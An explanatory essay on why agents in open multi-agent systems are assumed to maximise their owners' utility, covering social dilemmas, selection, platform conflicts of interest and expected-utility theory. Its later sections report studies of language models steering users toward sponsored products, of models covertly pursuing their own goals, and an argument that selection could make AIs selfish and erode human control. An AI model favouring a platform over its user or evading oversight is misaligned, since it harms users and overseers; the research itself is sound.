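# Why agents in open systems pursue individual utility, and the tension with cooperative system-wide goals

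## What is an open system, and whom do its agents serve?

In research on multi-agent systems, an open system is one that software agents with different owners can join and leave, and that has no authority controlling all of them. Online marketplaces and peer-to-peer networks are examples. An agent is a program that chooses actions on behalf of its owner, the person or organisation whose aims it is meant to serve. The literature also calls the owner a "stakeholder" or "principal".

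Researchers commonly expect each agent in an open system to maximise its owner's utility, a number that represents how strongly the owner prefers an outcome. The people who run or rely on the system usually also want it to work well for the participants as a whole. These aims can conflict, sometimes so badly that every owner ends up worse off than if all the agents had shown restraint.

### Open and closed systems

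The standard description of openness comes from work on computer networks. In their survey *Trust in multi-agent systems*, Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings (2004) describe open systems as having many components spread across a network, decentralised control, and constant change while the system runs. Their examples include web services and electronic business. They add that the agents are likely to represent different stakeholders with their own aims, and infer that the most plausible design strategy for an agent is to maximise its individual utility. That inference is separate from the definition and needs its own defence.

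In a closed system, by contrast, one designer controls every part. An insurer that runs its own claims-processing software can give every agent the same objective and rewrite an agent that interferes with another. The operator of a marketplace can change its own software but not the buyers' agents, which belong to the buyers.

Systems can be open to different degrees. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study by Australia's Gradient Institute, sorts deployments by the minimum governance that any two interacting agents share. Under "singular governance", one organisation governs every agent. Under "federated governance", several organisations send agents into a shared environment with agreed rules, and each governs only its own. In "open environments", there is no central authority, and agents deal with counterparties that nobody vouches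 for. The older definition of an open system is wider than this third category. It includes a marketplace with a rulebook if outsiders can bring their own agents, since the rulebook constrains what the agents do but leaves their aims to their owners.

Divided ownership causes trouble even in very small groups. *MPAC* (Qian, Fang and Li, 2026) calls a session "multi-principal" when at least two independent principals have agents in it and none has authority over the others' agents. It describes two engineers on the same team, each with a coding agent that can edit all of a shared codebase. One agent starts fixing a bug in the login code while the other reorganises the same files. A single principal could settle any disagreement between the agents, but here neither engineer can give orders to the other's agent. The agents may overwrite each other's work, or produce a merged version that looks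 plausible but is inconsistent. According to the paper, the two protocols the industry has converged on, one for connecting agents to tools and one for delegating tasks between agents, both assume a single principal.

An open system divides authority in the same way as two engineers on a team, or a family whose three agents plan a holiday together, but it also has free entry and exit. The team and the family are not quite open systems, because their members know one another and strangers cannot join.

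### Personal agents in 2026

Azhar (2026), in *Your agent, whose interests?*, traces the idea of an agent as a personal assistant to Pattie Maes, who wrote in 1994 of agents that would learn from their users and assist them. Such agents became a mass product in 2026. They run on large language models, and Reid and colleagues describe the loop that makes such a system an agent: the model plans how to make progress on a task, acts through its tools, observes the outcome and repeats.

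OpenAI's version, Dots, is a feature of ChatGPT that can browse the web, send emails and make purchases for a user, depending on which accounts the user lets it access. OpenAI launched Dots in September for subscribers paying $100 a month. On 2 December, it extended them to the $20 plan and brought them to Britain, Switzerland and the European Economic Area (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). Their main rival is Meta's Muse. By late October, more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse accounts, according to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (Veiga, 2026, *Meta Q3 revenue tops estimates*).

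Neither product is an open system by itself. Each Muse runs on an isolated computer in the cloud that no one else's agent can reach, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). But an assistant that books a table or negotiates a bill uses websites and inboxes that other people's assistants use too, and neither Meta nor OpenAI controls all of that traffic.

It is less clear how far agents already meet one another in this way. Reid and colleagues consulted industry in mid-2026, before Muse existed, and found that companies rarely set out to connect several agents into one system, though consumers' agents had begun to appear as "users" of customer-facing services. This use by consumers' agents has continued. On 30 November, Business Quarter's *AI agents complicate restaurant booking operations* (2026) reported that British restaurants were struggling to manage automated reservation requests,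 which emerged alongside Muse's British launch. A restaurant has a fixed number of tables, and each assistant requesting one works for a different diner.

Companies openly market these agents as serving their users. Meta presents Muse as able to negotiate on a person's behalf, and gives "selling a car for more" and "lowering a bill" as examples of better results. Both come at the expense of another party, either a buyer who pays more or a company that collects less.

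"Owner" is a slightly awkward word for the person who benefits, because the users of Muse do not own the software. Meta built and runs it, and also stands to benefit. Bell (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*, reports that Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than the company's apps do. The technology writer John Battelle has urged people not to use such agents at all. Battelle (2026), in *Get An Agent Who Works For You*, argues that the big consumer platforms make money by turning people's attention and purchases into advertising products, and that an agent from such a company does not really work for the user. Azhar raises a similar worry about an assistant that stands between a person and everything they buy.

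Meta responds that users decide what Muse can access, that Muse checks with them before it sends an email or buys something, and that it does not share their conversations with the company's advertising systems. Battelle's argument rests on how the platforms make money, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that Muse has steered anyone wrong. If the suspicion is correct, the agent serves both the user and the platform, and it is hard to say whose utility it maximises. The classical theory sets this problem aside by assuming a faithful agent with one owner, though even faithful agents cause problems.

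### The benevolence assumption

The first researchers to build groups of cooperating programs had no need to ask whose interests each program served. Their field, distributed artificial intelligence, studied how several machines could share a task and finish it faster than one could, or do things that one could not. *Deals Among Rational Agents* (Rosenschein and Genesereth, 1985) observed that virtually everyone in the field assumed that agents had identical or at least non-conflicting goals, and named this the "benevolent agent assumption". Under this assumption, agents hand over data on request and carry out whatever tasks the others ask of them.

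They complained that a theory of agents that never disagree left out most of the interesting cases. They imagined an automated secretary that has to arrange a meeting with another person's automated secretary "while properly representing the desires of its owner", and self-driving military vehicles from two allied armies that meet in the field with different objectives and some reason to cooperate. Even robots that build a space station together, with one overall goal, might disagree over details when fuel runs low. The conflict in these cases is only partial, and a compromise can usually benefit both sides, but a theory that assumes agents never disagree cannot describe how they would reach one.

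To describe such encounters, they borrowed the payoff matrix from game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. In one of their matrices, two players each choose between moves A and B. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff and the second is the column player's.

| | Column plays A | Column plays B |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays A** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |
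| **Row plays B** | 3, 5 | 0, 1 |

Suppose the row player treats the column player's move as fixed. If column plays A, row gets 4 by playing A and 3 by playing B. If column plays B, row gets 2 by playing A and 0 by playing B. Row does better with A in either case. Rosenschein and Genesereth call this reasoning "case analysis". A column player who expects row to reason this way will play B, for a payoff of 2 instead of 1. Each player then gets 2. If row had played B and column had played A, row would have gotten 3 and column 5.

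Outcomes like this one had been a problem for the theory, which would ideally prove that rational agents never settle on a joint move when another is better for all of them. Rosenschein and Genesereth report that earlier work on agents without communication had been unable to prove this, and they attribute the failure to the lack of communication.

Rosenschein later moved to Hebrew University. By his own account, this research widened distributed AI to cover self-interested agents and was the first in AI to use game theory to analyse how agents interact. *Rules of Encounter*, the 1994 book he wrote with Gilad Zlotkin, draws on the work of the following nine years. Its agents come from different designers and share no measure of success that a designer could tell them all to pursue. Multi-agent research has largely kept this starting point.

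Dropping the benevolence assumption, however, means only that the designer of one agent cannot count on help from agents with different owners. Those agents may still help one another, and often will when they benefit from it. Self-interest is a stronger assumption, under which each agent maximises its own owner's utility and gives no independent weight to anyone else's. The following example assumes self-interest for the sake of argument.

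### Ten assistants and one service

Suppose ten personal assistants, each with a different owner, use the same online service, such as a restaurant booking page. Each assistant can use it with restraint, asking once for the table its owner wants, or aggressively, sending repeated requests and holding several tables while its owner decides. The assistants each choose once, all at the same time, and none can make a binding commitment in advance.

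Let *c* be the number of assistants that choose restraint. Restraint keeps the service fast and its listings accurate for everybody, aggressive users included, so every assistant receives 2*c*/10. An aggressive assistant receives 1 on top of that, for the better table it secures. The figures are illustrative, and they give these payoffs:

| Restrained users (*c*) | Payoff to each restrained user | Payoff to each aggressive user | Sum of all ten payoffs |
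|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.0 | – | 20 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 19 |
| 5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 15 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 11 |
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 10 |

If all ten show restraint, each gets 2. If one turns aggressive, it gets 2.8 and the other nine drop to 1.8. If all ten are aggressive, each gets 1.

What should a single assistant do, if it cares only about its owner's payoff? Say that *k* of the other nine are restrained. If the assistant joins them, there are *k* + 1 restrained users and it receives 2(*k* + 1)/10. If it is aggressive, there are only *k*, and it receives 2*k*/10 + 1. The difference is

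(2*k*/10 + 1) − 2(*k* + 1)/10 = 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

The *k* has dropped out. Switching to aggressive use gains 0.8 whether all the others are restrained, or none of them, or any number in between. (Within a row of the table the gap between the two kinds of user is 1, but an assistant that switches also moves the whole group down a row, which costs it 0.2.)

A strategy is dominant when it does better for a party than any alternative, whatever the others do. Aggressive use is dominant here for all ten assistants, so none of them needs to predict what the others will choose or distrust them.

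A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each party, from which no single party gains by changing its own. Ten aggressive assistants are in equilibrium because one that switched to restraint would fall from 1 to 0.2. This is the only equilibrium in the example, since in any other arrangement, including universal restraint, every restrained assistant could gain 0.8 by switching to aggression. The term "equilibrium" describes stability and doesn't imply that the outcome is good.

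In this case the outcome is bad, since every owner gets 1 when every owner could have had 2. A social dilemma is a situation in which each party gains by defecting, yet all are better off if all cooperate. Here, cooperating means restraint and defecting means aggressive use. An assistant that defects may be doing exactly what its owner asked, so the terms don't imply praise or blame.

There are two ways to state what the ten owners have lost. The first is that they have missed a Pareto improvement, a change that leaves at least one party better off and nobody worse off. If all ten switched from aggressive to restrained use, everyone's payoff would rise from 1 to 2. Having six restrained users would also be a Pareto improvement, since the restrained would get 1.2 and the aggressive 2.2, both above the equilibrium payoff of 1. With only four, the restrained would get 0.8, less than if everyone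 were aggressive.

The other measure is total welfare, the sum of all the payoffs, which in this example equals 10 + *c*. Each assistant that turns aggressive lowers it by 1, because that assistant gains 0.8 while the other nine lose 0.2 each, or 1.8 in total. Total welfare can rise without a Pareto improvement. If nine assistants are restrained and the tenth switches from aggression to restraint, total welfare rises from 19 to 20, but the tenth owner's payoff falls from 2.8 to 2. Adding up payoffs also requires assuming that a unit is worth the same to every owner, which Pareto comparisons do not require.

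## Why expect each owner's agent to maximise that owner's utility?

The ten assistants all turn aggressive because each is assumed to care only about its own owner's payoff. Researchers rarely defend this assumption at length. Ramchurn and colleagues take two sentences to argue that, because stakeholders differ, individual maximisation is "the most plausible design strategy", and cite John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book on game theory in support.

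The rest of their survey supplies what those sentences leave out. The full argument has four premises:

1. The owners have different aims.
2. Each owner chooses its own agent or instructs it.
3. The outcomes of the agents' interactions are uncertain.
4. No authority can impose a common goal on all the agents.

Each agent therefore maximises its owner's expected utility, which is the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

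An open system lacks the shared objective of a closed one because owners have different aims and there is no authority over them. The owner's choice ties each agent to that owner's aims. The agent maximises *expected* utility because it acts under uncertainty. An assistant that asks for a table, for example, does not know how many others are asking. The axioms of utility theory describe how a consistent party weighs such risks, but not what that party cares about.

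The premises do not fully answer this question, because owners with different aims may still want their agents to consider others. Rasmusson and Janson (1999), in *Agents, self-interest and electronic markets*, try to answer it by considering which agents people would use. They argue that people will build self-interested agents if they can create their own, and will choose a self-interested agent over one that profits somebody else at their expense. If only agents that profit somebody else are available, people will use them only for tasks where having no agent would be worse. On this view, a software travel agent should look after its client, not the airlines' profits.

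This argument is persuasive about travel agents, but the choice is a little biased because it omits an agent that works hard for its owner and still declines to hold four tables at once. In the booking example, that restraint lowers the owner's utility by 0.8, which some owners might accept.

Rasmusson and Janson add that participants in an open system cannot agree whose goals matter more, because in general no single measure of everybody's welfare exists. This is a good reason to doubt that agents will maximise total welfare, but a weaker reason to doubt that they could agree on restraint. All ten owners are better off when every agent shows restraint than when every agent is aggressive, and this comparison doesn't require adding up their payoffs.

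### Recommendation, prediction or precaution

Ramchurn and colleagues were giving design advice, but two years later two of them joined a third researcher in making a forecast. In *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006) write that "because of different ownership" agents are "likely to be self-interested and may be unreliable". An earlier workshop version, *Developing an Integrated Trust and Reputation Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems*, had inferred much the same from divided ownership combined with free entry and exit, while the 2006 wording singles out ownership. They also say in the 2006 paper that a trust model must withstand lying "since the agents are self-interested", which drops the word "likely" and turns the forecast into a working assumption for designing safeguards.

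These are three different claims, and they need different evidence.

The recommendation is that a designer who works for one owner should build an agent that maximises that owner's utility. Supporting it requires showing that such an agent would serve the owner better than the alternatives over all the situations it is likely to meet. For a single round of the booking example, it is enough to show that aggression gains 0.8 whatever the others do. If the assistants will meet again and can retaliate, the calculation has to include the later rounds. Finding that most agents in use are considerate would not refute the recommendation, because their owners might be getting poor service. Ten owners who all follow the recommendation end up with 1 each, but this does not refute it either, because any one of them would have done worse by ignoring it alone.

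The prediction is that agents in open systems will maximise their owners' utility. Establishing this requires observations of what owners ask for, what developers build and what the agents then do, which a payoff table cannot provide.

The precaution is for rule designers to write rules that hold up even if every agent is self-interested. Zlotkin and Rosenschein (1996) take a similar approach in *Mechanisms for Automated Negotiation in State Oriented Domains*. They assume that "separate, self-interested designers" built the agents, and they want the rules to be stable, meaning that no company should gain by rebuilding its agents with manipulative strategies. They argue that stability matters most in open systems because newcomers keep arriving with new goals and strategies.

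Guarding against self-interested agents can be sensible even if most agents turn out not to be self-interested, just as a bank checks signatures without expecting most of its customers to forge them. The rule-writer needs to know how much damage a few self-interested agents could do and what drawbacks the protection has. *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (2026) suggests, for instance, that a platform could cap allocations if the agents of well-resourced users kept monopolising appointment slots. A cap is easy to apply, though it also stops the occasional user with a good reason to want two appointments. Other protections are harder to apply, and Ramchurn and colleagues point out that some constraints that force voters to tell the truth make the voting procedure computationally intractable.

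### Selection without anyone's intent

Self-interested agents might spread even if few owners set out to use them. Suppose that some agents earn more for their owners than others, and that owners copy the agents that earn more and drop those that earn less. The low earners then disappear, even if nobody wants or understands this result.

Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) simulated selection among AI agents in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*. They list the general requirements for selection, which come from biology: variation (agents behave differently), heredity (a copied agent behaves like the original) and differential propagation (some agents are copied more than others). They cite the economist Armen Alchian (1950) for the point that selection shapes behaviour in markets without participants being aware of it.

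In the booking example, if five assistants are restrained and five are aggressive, the restrained ones earn 1.0 each and the aggressive ones 2.0. An owner of a restrained assistant who notices this switches to an aggressive one and then earns 1.8. Aggressive assistants always earn exactly 1 more than restrained ones, so owners keep having a reason to switch until all ten assistants are aggressive. Each owner correctly saw that aggressive assistants earn more, but by then the average payoff has fallen from 1.5 to 1.

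The process depends on conditions that real markets may not meet. Owners need to be able to compare payoffs, but a diner who gets a table at nine does not usually learn that somebody else's assistant got one at half past seven. Owners may also judge an agent by how much effort it saves them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, in a National Bureau of Economic Research conference paper, expect demand for AI agents to depend partly on how users trade the quality of decisions against the effort they save. Somebody who mainly wants to stop thinking about restaurant bookings may be happy with a mediocre negotiator.

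Switching also has to be easy, and owners need an alternative to switch to. An assistant that has learned its owner's habits and has access to their accounts is inconvenient to replace. Developers also limit the choice. Ao and Wu (2026) note in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that OpenAI and Anthropic both combine rules that users cannot override with behaviour they can adjust, while xAI puts more emphasis on user control, within guardrails. If every developer blocked a tactic, owners could not spread it by copying one another. Competition between developers might still loosen the limits.

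The last condition is that the groups have to be mixed. Suppose the booking service has two copies with ten users each. On one, nine assistants are restrained and earn 1.8 each, and the single aggressive one earns 2.8. On the other, one assistant is restrained and earns 0.2, and nine are aggressive and earn 1.2 each. The aggressive assistants earn more on both services. Yet across both services, restrained assistants average 1.64 and aggressive ones 1.36, because most restrained assistants share a service with other restrained ones. An owner who looks at those averages will copy restraint. The advantage lasts only as long as something keeps the restrained users together, since anyone who compares assistants on a single service still sees the aggressive ones earning more.

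Ao and Wu model a related case mathematically. People play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, the two-party version of a social dilemma, with a random partner. Some are selfish, and others are "conditional cooperators", who prefer to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Everyone picks either an unconstrained AI or a "moral AI" that cannot defect, and each side sees the other's choice. The moral AI makes a promise to cooperate credible, so some people cooperate who otherwise would not. But selfish people can exploit a partner whose AI cannot defect. They earn more, their share of the population grows, and demand for the moral AI eventually falls to zero.

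The result changes if people can refuse to deal after seeing the other side's AI. In one equilibrium, everybody adopts the moral AI and refuses to deal with anyone who does not. Both types of owner then earn the same, so selection stops. Other equilibria still favour selfish owners. Selection in this model acts on the owners' preferences rather than on the software, and the model cannot be used to tell which conditions hold in practice. In the model, selection for self-interest depends on cooperators being unable to avoid people who exploit them.

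Hendrycks (2024) makes a much stronger claim about selection in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. He argues that natural selection will make advanced AIs selfish, favouring themselves and their kin, and that this will erode human control. Such an agent would not maximise its owner's utility, so its owner would have good reason to get rid of it. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich compare selection by human choice to domestication, in which breeders favour docility and obedience. They agree with Hendrycks that AIs could well turn out selfish if they reproduced on their own, without human choice. As long as owners choose which agents to keep, selection favours agents that satisfy their owners, but whether those agents also serve their owners well depends on how much of the agents' behaviour the owners can see.

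### Owners who want to be fair

Rasmusson and Janson give the example of a traveller who has booked a room in a hotel that is now full. A cooperative agent would give the room to any stranger whose agent said the stranger wanted it more. They argue that if the transfer really raised total welfare, the stranger could pay the traveller for the inconvenience. If the stranger cannot pay, they say, then either welfare would fall or there is no common measure of it. The cognitive scientists Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rosaria Conte pointed out that helping others can itself bring happiness or self-esteem. Rasmusson and Janson dismiss the appeal to happiness, arguing that nobody can measure happiness on an absolute scale.

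This is not a strong reply, because how much the stranger will pay depends as much on what they can afford as on what they need. And a traveller can prefer to be considerate without having an absolute scale of happiness.

A better defence is to count fairness as part of the owner's utility. Ao and Wu do this by giving conditional cooperators a bonus, *b*, when both sides cooperate. In the booking example, an owner who values restraint in itself at more than 0.8 gets more utility from a restrained assistant, whatever the other nine do. The assistant still maximises its owner's utility, but this no longer implies that it will be aggressive, and we can't predict what it will do without knowing what its owner values.

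Defenders can also argue that fair owners will often behave like selfish ones. Call the four payoffs in Ao and Wu's game *T* for defecting against a cooperator, *R* for mutual cooperation, *P* for mutual defection and *S* for cooperating against a defector, in descending order. A conditional cooperator who thinks that the other side will cooperate with probability *p* does at least as well by cooperating if

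*p*(*R* + *b*) + (1 − *p*)*S* ≥ *pT* + (1 − *p*)*P*.

With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 and a bonus of 2, the condition becomes 4*p* ≥ 1 + 2*p*, so *p* must be at least one half. Selfish people always defect, so if only 40% of the population are conditional cooperators and nobody can tell who they are, *p* cannot exceed 0.4 and everyone defects. Even two owners who are both conditional cooperators would defect against each other.

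Delegation may weaken fairness further. In experiments by Nils Köbis and colleagues, which Ao and Wu summarise, people requested more dishonesty when they could give a machine a high-level goal than when they had to dictate each action. The machines also carried out fully unethical instructions much more often than human delegates did. An owner who would never hold four tables might still tell an assistant to "get the best one" without asking how it will do so.

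### Which party does the agent serve?

The argument depends on the assumption that an agent works for the person who uses it. John Battelle's suspicion of agents from advertising companies challenges that assumption, and there is now some experimental evidence on the question.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models recommend one of two flights. The company running the assistant earned a commission on the more expensive one, and its instructions encouraged but did not require the model to favour sponsored airlines. Of 23 models, 18 recommended the more expensive flight more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials, GPT-5.1 in 50%, Gemini 3 Pro in 37% and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. On average, models recommended it 64% of the time to users who seemed well off and 49% of the time to users who seemed poor. Newer models have since replaced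 these.

The bias seems to come from what the company asks for. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, found that models described sponsored and unsponsored books in almost the same way until they were told to persuade. Li (2026), in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*, tested a setup in which one model only chose which question to ask a simulated shopper, and a separate recommender that had no information about the sponsor picked the product. Telling the first model that the platform would benefit from one product changed none of the 40 choices. Telling it to ask about the sponsor's strong point and leave out the rival's raised sponsored picks from 40% to 70%. So a hint was enough to sway most models in the flight test but had no effect in Li's, where the model had less direct control over the result.

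According to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026), a user instruction of about thirty tokens (word fragments) removed the preference for sponsored products, except harmful ones, in all twelve models tested. But users have to suspect a problem before they give such an instruction. *The Next Paradigm Is User-Centric Agent, Not Platform-Centric Service* (2026) warns that a platform's influence can build up through small choices that each look reasonable, such as which provider an agent selects by default. Owners cannot abandon an agent over a bias they never notice, so selection does not remove it.

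*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) treats a developer's interest in keeping users engaged as a conflict of interest even where it does no harm. Correcting the assistant's answers would not remove the conflict, because the developer would still control the product and profit from engagement.

Defenders have two replies. One is that these cases depart from what an agent ought to be. *ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) argues that a general assistant should stay neutral between merchants, and that a brand that wants a salesperson should deploy a separate agent open about its role. Each side would then have its own representative, as Rasmusson and Janson expected. In *Who Do AI Agents Work For?*, a report for the Open Markets Institute, Sally Hubbard asks policymakers to ensure either that agents work for their users or that users understand when they do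 not.

The other reply is to name the company as the owner. The agent then maximises the company's utility, and the argument survives with different parties in it. This is fair, but changing the parties can change the outcome. Suppose that one company runs *m* of the ten booking assistants and wants the highest total payoff for its own users. Making one of them aggressive gains that user 0.8 and costs each of the company's other *m* − 1 users 0.2. The net gain is

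0.8 − 0.2(*m* − 1) = 1 − 0.2*m*.

The company gains from aggression if it has four assistants or fewer, breaks even with five, and loses with six or more. With six or more, it will keep all its assistants restrained out of self-interest alone. A company that cared more about commissions than about its users' tables would calculate differently.

### Agents that fail their owners

Even an agent with only one owner can serve that owner badly. Economists study this as the principal-agent problem, in which one party (the principal) delegates a task to another (the agent) that knows more and may want something else. Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar (2026) apply it to AI in *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems*. They distinguish hidden information, where the principal cannot tell what sort of agent it is dealing with, from hidden action, where it cannot see what the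 agent does after taking the job. The gap between what the principal wanted and what it gets is called the "agency loss".

Their example is a gold mine whose owner cannot see how hard a miner works. A find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one third to two thirds. On a flat wage, the miner slacks off and the owner's expected profit is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gives the miner enough reason to work hard and raises the owner's expected profit to about $1,433. Their suggested remedies for AI agents include closer monitoring, feedback based on outcomes, and tougher screening before deployment.

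Rauba and colleagues worry mainly about language models that covertly pursue their own goals, but a model that is merely easy to influence can also cause problems. *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) tested six leading models on websites with "nudges", design features meant to steer human visitors, and found the models highly susceptible. More deliberation changed which nudges worked best but did not make the models immune. The order of listings also affects choices, but in 7,000 shopping sessions with five models, Wadi and Ma (2026) found this effect concentrated at low reasoning effort.

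A defender can answer that mistakes make an agent worse at maximising its owner's utility, but no more public-spirited. An owner whose assistant is swayed by page layout wants it fixed, so the recommendation to designers still holds. Mistakes weaken the prediction more, because a website that knows how to nudge an assistant can steer it away from its owner's interests, making the owner's utility a poor guide to what it will do. *SovereignPA-Bench* (2026) tested 17 open-weight models as personal agents on platforms whose goals differed from the user's, and they performed worse than a simple rule-based agent. The models had more difficulty with the platforms' requests for data and the users' consent rules than with ranking options.

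Unreliability and self-interest are separate problems for whoever writes the rules. A fee for each extra table deters an assistant that seeks its owner's gain, but not one that overlooks the fee.

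## What does expected-utility theory prove about such agents?

A theorem in von Neumann and Morgenstern's book covers choice under risk by a single chooser, which may be a person, a company or a program. If the chooser's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, the chooser acts as if it were maximising the average of some numerical score.

A gamble assigns known probabilities to outcomes, which can themselves be gambles. *X* ≽ *Y* means that the chooser likes *X* at least as much as *Y*, *X* ≻ *Y* means that it likes *X* strictly more, and *X* ~ *Y* means that it is indifferent, liking each at least as much as the other. The gamble *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* gives *X* with probability *p* and *Z* otherwise.

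| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The chooser can compare any two gambles. | *X* ≽ *Y* or *Y* ≽ *X* |
| Transitivity | Preferences do not run in circles. | If *X* ≽ *Y* and *Y* ≽ *Z*, then *X* ≽ *Z* |
| Continuity | Nothing is so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs everything else. | If *X* ≻ *Y* ≻ *Z*, some *p* and *q* strictly between 0 and 1 give *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *Y* ≻ *qX* + (1 − *q*)*Z* |
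| Independence | Mixing the same third gamble into both options, in the same proportion, does not change which is better. | If *X* ≻ *Y*, then *pX* + (1 − *p*)*Z* ≻ *pY* + (1 − *p*)*Z* for every *Z* and every *p* strictly between 0 and 1 |

The theorem says that preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a function *u*, giving a number to each outcome, such that

*X* ≽ *Y* exactly when EU(*X*) ≥ EU(*Y*).

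Here EU(*X*) is the expected utility of *X*, calculated with *u*. The function *u* is unique except for its unit and zero point, so any function *u*′ = *au* + *b* with *a* greater than 0 represents the same preferences, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit represent the same temperatures. The "as if" is needed because a chooser can satisfy the theorem without doing the arithmetic.

### Measuring one owner's utility

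Suppose Maya prefers a restaurant table at half past seven to one at nine, and prefers either to no table. Her assistant can set the utility of the best outcome at 1 and of the worst at 0. To find the utility of the nine o'clock table, it asks her to choose between that table for certain and a gamble that gives her the earlier table with probability *p* and no table otherwise. If *p* is 0.9 she takes the gamble, and if *p* is 0.3 she takes the nine o'clock table. At 0.6 she is indifferent, so the nine o'clock table has a utility of 0.6.

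Now suppose the assistant holds the nine o'clock table, and the restaurant offers to exchange it for a place on a waiting list. The list leads to the earlier table with probability 0.5, to a nine o'clock table with probability 0.3, and to nothing with probability 0.2. Its expected utility is

0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.68,

which is more than 0.6, so the assistant should join the list. Another diner, Tom, ranks the three outcomes in the same order but puts the nine o'clock table at 0.8. For him the list is worth 0.5 + 0.24 = 0.74, and his assistant should keep the table.

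*Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* (Gustafsson and Kowalczyk, 2025) uses repeated substitution to explain why we multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results. Maya regards a nine o'clock table as just as good as a 0.6 chance of one at half past seven, so a 0.3 chance of nine o'clock is as good to her as a 0.18 chance of half past seven. After that substitution, both options are gambles between the best and worst outcomes, with a 0.68 chance of the best if she joins the waiting list and a 0.6 chance if she keeps her table. She therefore prefers the waiting list. Continuity guarantees that a suitable *p* exists, and independence allows the substitution.

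The figure of 0.6 measures what Maya would risk to get the earlier table, so it reflects her attitude to gambling as well as how much she would enjoy dinner at nine.

### When nobody knows the odds

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem applies when the odds are given, as they were when Maya's restaurant quoted them. It doesn't cover cases where an assistant has to guess the odds, as it usually does in an open system because it doesn't know how many others want the same table.

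The statistician Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954). He replaced gambles with "acts", which give an outcome for each possible state of the world. The chooser cannot control the state. Joining the waiting list, for instance, yields the earlier table if somebody cancels and nothing if nobody does. Savage showed that if a chooser's preferences among acts satisfy six axioms, they determine a unique set of probabilities for the states and a utility function, up to unit and zero point as before. The chooser then acts as if maximising expected utility with those probabilities.

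We infer the probabilities from an agent's choices between bets. If Maya would rather win a free dinner if there is a cancellation tonight than if there is one tomorrow, she must think a cancellation tonight is more likely. One axiom supports this inference by requiring that her choice stay the same when the prize changes. Another, the "sure-thing principle", serves as the independence axiom by requiring that her preference between two acts depend only on the states in which their outcomes differ.

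Savage's probabilities describe the chooser's own beliefs, which need not be accurate. Two assistants could hold very different beliefs about the same waiting list and both satisfy all six axioms.

### Consistency is not selfishness

None of these axioms refers to who benefits from an outcome. An owner in the booking example could care only about the total payoff of all ten users, which is 10 plus the number of restrained assistants. If *k* of the other nine assistants are restrained, the total is 11 + *k* when this owner's assistant is restrained and 10 + *k* when it is aggressive, so restraint is better by 1 whatever the assistant believes about the others. This owner satisfies every axiom, and the assistant maximises the owner's expected utility by being restrained. A self-interested owner, whose assistant would be aggressive, satisfies the same axioms, as does an owner who takes pleasure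 in other people going hungry.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) describes as a common misconception the idea that a utility function must ignore ethical considerations, and attributes it to how often economic models assume selfish preferences. Sen's *Rational Fools* (1977), the classic attack on those models, criticizes the economist Francis Edgeworth, who wrote in 1881 that "every agent is actuated only by self-interest".

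Edgeworth's principle becomes trivially true if we count whatever people choose as being in their interest. Sen calls this "definitional egoism" and thinks it gives an arbitrarily narrow idea of rationality. In response, he distinguishes two motives, sympathy and commitment. Someone who gives up a spare table because it pains them to see others turned away acts from sympathy, and feels better for it. Someone who would happily have kept the table, but gives it up because they think hoarding is wrong, acts from commitment. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, observes that sympathy is less of a challenge to orthodox theory than commitment is. Sympathy makes other people's welfare part of one's own, whereas commitment can lead a person to choose what leaves them worse off.

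The game theorist Ken Binmore gives the standard reply that utility merely describes choice. On this view, the theorist observes consistent choices and then assigns numbers that fit them, so nobody chooses an option *because* it has more utility. Unselfish choices can be as consistent as selfish ones, and Sen's committed diner has a utility function in which hoarding ranks low.

Binmore's reply shows that the mathematics doesn't assume selfishness, but it also means that "agents maximise utility" predicts very little. If utility is whatever fits an agent's choices, both the restrained and the aggressive assistants maximise it. The reply helps a designer even less, because an unbuilt assistant has made no choices to describe. The designer has to get a ranking of outcomes from somewhere else, normally the owner.

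Some commitments don't fit the theory either. Suppose Tom forbids his assistant to lie, whatever the gain. He prefers an honest booking to no booking, and no booking to a lie. Continuity then requires him to accept some gamble between an honest booking and a lie over no booking, if the chance of the lie is small enough. If he refuses every such gamble, no standard utility function represents his preferences. The encyclopedia mentions this difficulty with absolute prohibitions and adds that they are hard to follow under risk, since very many acts carry some small chance of breaking them.

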